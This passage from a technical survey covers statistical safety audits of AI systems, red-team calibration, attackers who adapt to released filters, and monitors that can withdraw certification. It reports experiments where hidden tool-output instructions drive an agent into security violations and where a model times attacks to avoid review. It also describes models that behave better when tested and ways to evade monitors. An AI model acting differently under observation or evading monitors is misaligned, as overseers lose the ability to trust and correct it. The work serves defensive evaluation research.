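The first experiment used 448 science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85%, the minimum share was 5%, and $m$ was 40. Each audit had at most 250 tests, and there were 100 repetitions. In three of the four scenarios, chemistry questions were a failure mode. Accuracies on them ranged from 25–40% in the most severe case to 60–77% in the mildest. The adaptive auditor retrained small neural networks after every result to predict which questions the system would get wrong.

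Adaptive auditors detected the failure modes much more often than auditors with a fixed plan. The test that both estimated the accuracy and allowed for a late start did best. An auditor who knew the failing group in advance needed only 15 to 25 tests. When there was no failure mode, no method reported one, and the system usually passed.

In the second experiment, a language model extracted information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. The auditor wasn't given the accuracy of any category, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). The same version of the test again had the highest detection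 rate, apart from an auditor that was given the list of weak categories in advance.

The draw within a group must be random, because an auditor who always picked the input most likely to fail would be testing that input rather than a group with a 5% share. A red team that writes its own prompts may not know what share of traffic they represent, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a failure mode found this way may be rarer than $\epsilon$.

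The minimum share also limits the audit's ability to rule out rare harms. If the model gives weapon instructions in response to one request in 20,000, these failures make up at most $0.00005/0.05 = 0.1\%$ of the requests in any group with a 5% share. A model could therefore pass an audit that limits the failure rate of every such group to 1% and still cause this harm.

### When a search finds nothing

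A search can refute a safety claim with few tests. With $\lambda = 10$, two failures in a row are enough to reject the 1% claim. Passing a system takes more tests, and the number depends on the threshold. If the auditor bets on perfect accuracy, the second stake can reach 20 after 19 correct answers from test $m$ onwards at a threshold of 85%, or after 299 with a 1% limit on failures.

Even then, rejecting the auditor's hypothesis shows only that at least one group chosen from test $m$ onwards was not a failure mode. In the first experiment, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failure mode, because they seldom tested the failing group. Zhou and colleagues call these results mathematically correct but easy to mistake for evidence of robustness.

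The rule of three has the same limitation. If a red team gets 1,000 answers without a failure, the average failure probability of the prompts it chose is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, however it chose them. The same bound would apply to the harm rate in real use if the team's prompts were at least as likely to cause harm as real requests. A skilled team's prompts probably are, but a clean result provides no evidence of the team's skill. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one test writer found over four times as many failures as another in the same model, so a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety from some searches than from others.

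### Whole campaigns as trials

Kaur proposes measuring a red team's power directly. The team runs its whole procedure on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign elicits harm from the unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from the acceptable one. After $n$ independent campaigns without a success against a new model, the odds that this model is unsafe change by the factor

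$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

The first two columns of the table use Kaur's illustrative values, which are not measurements of any real red team.

| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Odds after one clean campaign | After five clean campaigns | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | × 0.11 | × 0.00002 | × 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | × 0.67 | × 0.13 | × 1.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

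One clean campaign of the first kind provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark that has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Five clean campaigns of the second kind provide slightly less evidence than one of the first. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough, because a team that succeeds against every model can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

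Calibration takes many campaigns too. Suppose the team succeeds in 18 of 20 campaigns against the unsafe model and in 2 of 20 against the acceptable one. The best estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, but with 95% confidence for each, $q_1$ could be as low as 0.72 and $q_0$ as high as 0.28. At those values, a clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.39 instead of 0.11, and lowering them by a factor of 100 takes five clean campaigns instead of three. The 40 calibration campaigns would be a lot of work for one release, but a developer could reuse the results for several releases if the procedure stays the same.

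The campaigns must also be independent. Kaur counts a hundred prompts that build on one another as one trial, and requires each new campaign to use a different operator or random seed and no information from the others. Five campaigns by the same experts, using notes from earlier ones, would not count as five independent trials.

The calibration also assumes that the new model, if unsafe, would be as easy to expose as the reference model. A reference model trained to be unsafe may have failures that are unusually easy to find. If the new model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its true $q_1$ is lower than the value measured on the reference model, and a clean campaign is weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

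## Attackers who respond to the released system

SAA assumes that the distribution of inputs doesn't depend on the option chosen. Most ordinary users of a filter fit this assumption because they never notice the filter's setting. Attackers violate it by trying different requests and sending more of the kind that gets through.

Suppose there are two types of attack and two filters, which let through the following shares of attacks:

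| Attacks | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1% | 10% |
| Type B | 40% | 10% |
| Test mix, 95% type A | 2.95% | 10% |
| After attackers switch to type B | 40% | 10% |

Filter 1 wins the test at any large sample size, since it lets through $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.0295$ of the test attacks. After its release, attackers learn that type B works 40 times as often as type A and switch to it. The share of attacks that filter 1 lets through is then 30 percentage points higher than filter 2's.

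A large enough test would have measured all four failure rates correctly, including the 40%. The developer's mistake was to weight them by a mix of attacks that changed once attackers saw filter 1. Filter 1 is the better choice only while type B makes up less than about 23% of attacks.

Let $D(x)$ be the distribution of requests that follows the release of setting $x$. The decision-dependent problem is

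$$\min_{x \in X}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim D(x)}[G(x,\xi)].$$

Requests logged under the current setting $x_0$ come from $D(x_0)$. The developer can use them to test how every other setting would handle today's requests, but not to learn which requests would arrive after switching to it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) traces work on problems where the distribution depends on the decision back to 1998 in stochastic programming.

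### Choosing for the worst attack type

A developer who can't predict the response can prepare for the worst one. Let $g_k(x)$ be the expected loss of setting $x$ on attacks of type $k$. The minimax choice is the setting with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_{x \in X}\; \max_{k}\; g_k(x).$$

In the worst case, filter 1 lets through 40% of attacks and filter 2 lets through 10%, so the developer picks filter 2. No mixture of the listed types can exceed these rates. If attackers never switch, this choice is worse, because filter 2 lets through 10% of attacks instead of 2.95%.

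To find the minimax choice, the developer has to estimate the loss of every setting on every type. For one setting and one type, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of $n$ tests is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $K$ types there are $|X|K$ such averages, and the union bound gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|X|K}{\alpha}.$$

For 20 settings, 50 types, an error of 0.02 and an error probability of 0.05, this is $\ln(40{,}000)/0.0008 \approx 13{,}246$ tests per type, or 662,300 in total. With 500 types, the number per type rises only to about 16,100, but the total rises to about 8 million.

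The error of 0.02 applies to each estimate, so the choice is guaranteed only to be within 0.04 of the best worst case. Reducing that gap to 0.02 takes about 53,000 tests per type with this formula. The choice can go wrong only if a bad setting looks too good on its own worst type or the best setting looks too bad on some type, and counting only these errors lowers the number of tests to about 36,000 per type.

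The calculation also assumes that attackers choose a type of request but send random examples of it. If filter 2 always lets through the same 10% of type B requests, attackers can find one and repeat it, and the failure rate becomes 100%. To account for this, the developer would have to treat those requests as a separate type.

### Attack types missing from the list

The minimax guarantee covers only the listed attack types. Filter 2 might let through every attack of some unlisted type C, and tests on types A and B would not detect this.

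The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, estimates how common unseen types are. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a developer sorts 10,000 logged attacks into types and finds 50 types with a single example, unseen types make up an estimated 0.5% of attacks. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) gives an upper limit for finite samples. With $N_1$ types seen once in $N$ observations, it is

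$$\frac{N_1}{N} + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{N}},$$

or about 9.7% here at 95% confidence.

Both the estimate and the limit require independent draws from one distribution, a condition that *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) also specifies. Attackers who find a type that works will reuse it and tell others, so its share can rise from 0.5% to nearly 100%.

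Software security researchers use the estimator in a more limited way when they test programs with fuzzers, tools that automatically generate large numbers of inputs. *STADS* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate to bound the probability that an error remains undiscovered after a run that finds no errors, but only for errors within the fuzzer's search space. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the estimate to attackers "with similar or less resources" than the tester.

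An attacker's chance of finding a new type depends heavily on how many attempts they can make. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of success, while one who makes 100,000 is almost certain to succeed. A low estimate of the chance per attempt is therefore weak evidence that attackers won't find a new type, though a high estimate is a good reason to keep searching for new types.

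### Re-optimizing after each response

A developer can also wait for attackers to respond, collect new data and choose again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this process for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to a customer it considers risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Repeated re-optimization chooses the best option for the distribution that the previous option produced:

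$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim D(x_t)}[G(x,\xi)].$$

If this process settles, it settles at a stable point, an option that is the best response to the distribution it produces. A stable point can differ from the performative optimum, which solves the decision-dependent problem.

The process may never settle with the two filters. Suppose attackers prefer type A because it takes less effort, and return to the original mix whenever filter 2 is in use. Filter 1 looks better on that mix, so the developer switches to it, attackers move to type B, and the developer switches back. Filter 2 is the performative optimum, but it isn't stable. Over time, the switching lets 25% of attacks through, compared with 10% if the developer had kept filter 2.

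Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process converges to a unique stable point under three conditions:

1. **Limited sensitivity:** changing the decision by a distance $d$ moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. (This $\varepsilon$ is not the tolerance.)
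2. **Smoothness:** the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the decision or the data changes.
3. **Strong convexity:** the loss curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, like a bowl.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If the loss also changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every performative optimum. Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the process can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing.

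The theorem doesn't cover the filter, because a choice among 20 separate settings isn't convex and attackers who switch types all at once are highly sensitive to the decision. The finite-sample version also needs a great many observations. Halving the distance from the stable point multiplies the number that is enough for each round by about $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions in the data. The theory also assumes that the same option always produces the same distribution, which rules out attackers who improve with practice.

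*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds. In the filter example, giving all past rounds equal weight doesn't stop the cycle, but it reduces the average failure rate from 25% to about 16%. Filter 1 returns in only about one round in five.

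Another approach is to start with a very strict setting and relax it gradually. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, do this for a threshold $\lambda$, where a higher value is stricter. In each round, they collect fresh data under the current threshold and move to a looser one only if

$$\text{measured loss} + \text{sampling margin} + \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{current}}-\lambda_{\text{new}}) \le \text{limit}.$$

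The last term on the left accounts for how attackers respond to the change. Suppose the limit on harm is 1%, and the developer wants to lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85. If the lower threshold has a measured harm rate of 0.4% on current data, the sampling margin is 0.3 points and $\tau = 0.04$, then the last term is $0.04 \times 0.05$, or 0.2 points. The total is 0.9%, which is within the limit, so the developer can lower the threshold.

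With high probability, every threshold used along the way stays within the limit if $\tau$ is larger than the true sensitivity of the losses to the threshold. The developer usually doesn't know that sensitivity and has to estimate it from knowledge of the problem. A value that seems reasonable for gradual changes would be far too low for attackers who can raise the failure rate from 2.95% to 40% by changing tactics.

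### Attackers who wait for approval

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) asks what a finite test can guarantee if an attacker waits until the test is over to act. The evaluator treats a robot or AI agent as a black box, records whether each episode ends in a harmful event, and eventually issues a certificate. The attacker can interfere with the system's inputs, feedback or tools, and wants to cause as many harmful events as possible after certification.

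The impossibility result has four main assumptions:

- The attacker learns of the certificate before its next action.
- The evaluator can't withdraw the certificate and doesn't inspect later episodes.
- The attacker still has access after certification.
- While the attacker is inactive, everything the evaluator observes has the same distribution as for a system that nobody is attacking.

An attacker who waits will then receive the certificate exactly as often, and as early, as an unattacked system would. Let $v$ be the event rate under attack and $p_{\text{clean}}$ the rate without one. If the evaluator certifies unattacked systems with a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, and each certificate permits $H$ further episodes, the expected number of additional events is at least

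$$H\,(v-p_{\text{clean}})\,(1-\gamma).$$

With 1,000 episodes, event rates of 50% and 1%, and a 95% chance of certifying an unattacked system, the bound is about 466 additional events. The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer test or a different statistical method can't lower the bound, and only certifying fewer unattacked systems would.

The test is still valid, because it guarantees only that a system with a high event rate throughout the test will rarely pass. The fourth assumption also holds for people who first encounter a chatbot after its release, since they had no influence on the test.

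Singh also proves that waiting is the attacker's best strategy against one common sequential test, a form of the e-value tests that red teams can use. Attacking early can only delay the certificate. This stronger result assumes that each intervention affects only its own episode and that the attacker can switch interventions on and off without penalty or limit.

The first experiments used RoCo, a simulation in which language models control two robots. An event meant that the robots' planned paths came closer than a set threshold, not necessarily that they collided. In one campaign, the system received its certificate after three episodes. The attacker began suppressing collision warnings in the fifth episode, and events occurred in 34 of the 36 usable episodes after certification. The test was very easy to pass because it was designed only to rule out an event rate of 88%, and Singh doesn't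 propose it as a safety standard.

A second experiment measured the attack's effect more carefully, using AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent did simulated banking tasks, and the attack hid malicious instructions in the tools' output. After each of 48 tests, the same four tasks ran once with the attack and once without. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of the 192 tasks run with the attack and in none of the 191 that finished without it. Counting the one task that timed out without the attack as a violation, the attack added an average of 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

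In a third experiment, a language model controlled the attack without being told when certification occurred. Before each task it received a noisy signal, which read "review" 80% of the time during the test and 20% afterwards. The model caused 2.07 violations per run with this signal, compared with 1.41 when the signal was random. The evidence is weaker than for the second experiment because some outcomes were missing. Under the least favorable assumption about the missing outcomes, the difference shrinks from 0.67 to 0.28, and its interval includes zero. A simple program that always attacked from the 18th task onwards caused 1.77 violations per run, which is not clearly fewer than the model caused with the signal.

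Several of Singh's registered predictions failed. In three studies, language models read the evaluation rules and tried to name the constant event rate that would cause the most events after certification. They came close in 18%, 25% and 43% of calls, all below the 50% target, though many of the failures were missing answers.

### Monitoring with the power to withdraw approval

The impossibility result no longer applies if the evaluator keeps watching and can shut the system down. Singh's monitor bets against the claim that the event rate is at most a reference rate $p_0$. It divides its stake equally among $H$ possible higher rates, and stops the system permanently when the total reaches $1/\alpha$ times the starting stake. If the event rate of an unattacked system never exceeds $p_0$, the chance of a false alarm over $H$ episodes is at most $\alpha$. Whatever an attacker does, the number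 of events exceeds $p_0$ times the number of episodes run by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\ln\frac{H}{\alpha}+\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1.$$

This holds for $H \ge 8$, even if the attacker can see the monitor's current total. With a reference rate of 1%, a false-alarm probability of 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the limit is 431 events above the 100 that the reference rate allows. Without a monitor, an attack that succeeds half the time would cause about 5,000 events. For a million episodes, the limit rises only to about 4,560 because it grows roughly with the square root of $H$.

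A monitor that bets on a single higher rate is much weaker than the mixed one, because an attacker can keep the event rate just low enough that the stake tends to shrink. In Singh's calculations for 100 episodes of one robot task, the best attack caused about 35 events above the reference level under the single-rate monitor and about 14 under the mixed one.

Singh also tested monitoring in 48 AgentDojo deployments of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who knew the rule and the current total. The mixed monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment and raised no false alarms in 48 unattacked deployments. Part of the reduction came from completing fewer tasks, because the monitor shut down 45 of the 48 attacked deployments and an average of about 12 tasks were completed instead of 24. Violations per completed task fell from 0.50 to 0.31.

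The limit applies only to events that the monitor detects. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the true number can be twice the limit, and attackers have a reason to look for the kinds of harm it misses. They can also take advantage of a reference rate set above the normal rate. If the normal rate is 0.2% and the developer registers 1%, an attacker can add 80 events over 10,000 episodes without exceeding the reference level.

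### What a guarantee can still promise

Some argue that statistical guarantees fail against attackers who respond to the released system. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defenses by designing attacks specifically for them. Singh's result shows that a test before release can't limit what happens afterwards if the attacker waits until after release and nobody monitors the system.

Research on online learning, in which a decision maker chooses again in every round, reaches a similar conclusion. Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed option. Ordinary regret is calculated as if the attacks would have been the same under any option. If a developer keeps filter 2 and sees mostly type A attacks, filter 1 therefore appears to be the better choice, even though it would have brought on the type B attacks. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012),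 in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret, which accounts for how the attacker would have responded to the other option. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average policy regret that shrinks towards zero if the attacker can remember every past round.

The opposing position is that guarantees hold for a stated class of attackers, and that the developer can renew them by monitoring. Arora and colleagues also prove that average policy regret can shrink towards zero if attackers respond only to a limited number of recent rounds. The minimax choice covers attackers who use the listed types, and gradual relaxation covers attackers whose response stays within the assumed limit.

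The second position is convincing for harm that is frequent, visible and reversible. Suppose the developer releases filter 1 and monitors it by betting against a failure rate of 5%, with an alternative of 40%. If all attacks are type B, the monitor raises an alarm after about seven judged attacks on average. If the developer judges one attack in a hundred, about 280 of 700 attempts will have succeeded by then. That may be acceptable if the harm is rude answers, and the developer can then switch to filter 2.

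The case for monitoring is much less convincing when a single successful attack does lasting damage, for example by producing working weapon instructions. The alarm then comes too late, and the developer has to rely on a claim about what attackers can do, which no number of test prompts can establish. Monitoring also does little for a developer who publishes the model's weights, because other people can run copies without the filter, and nobody can recall those copies.
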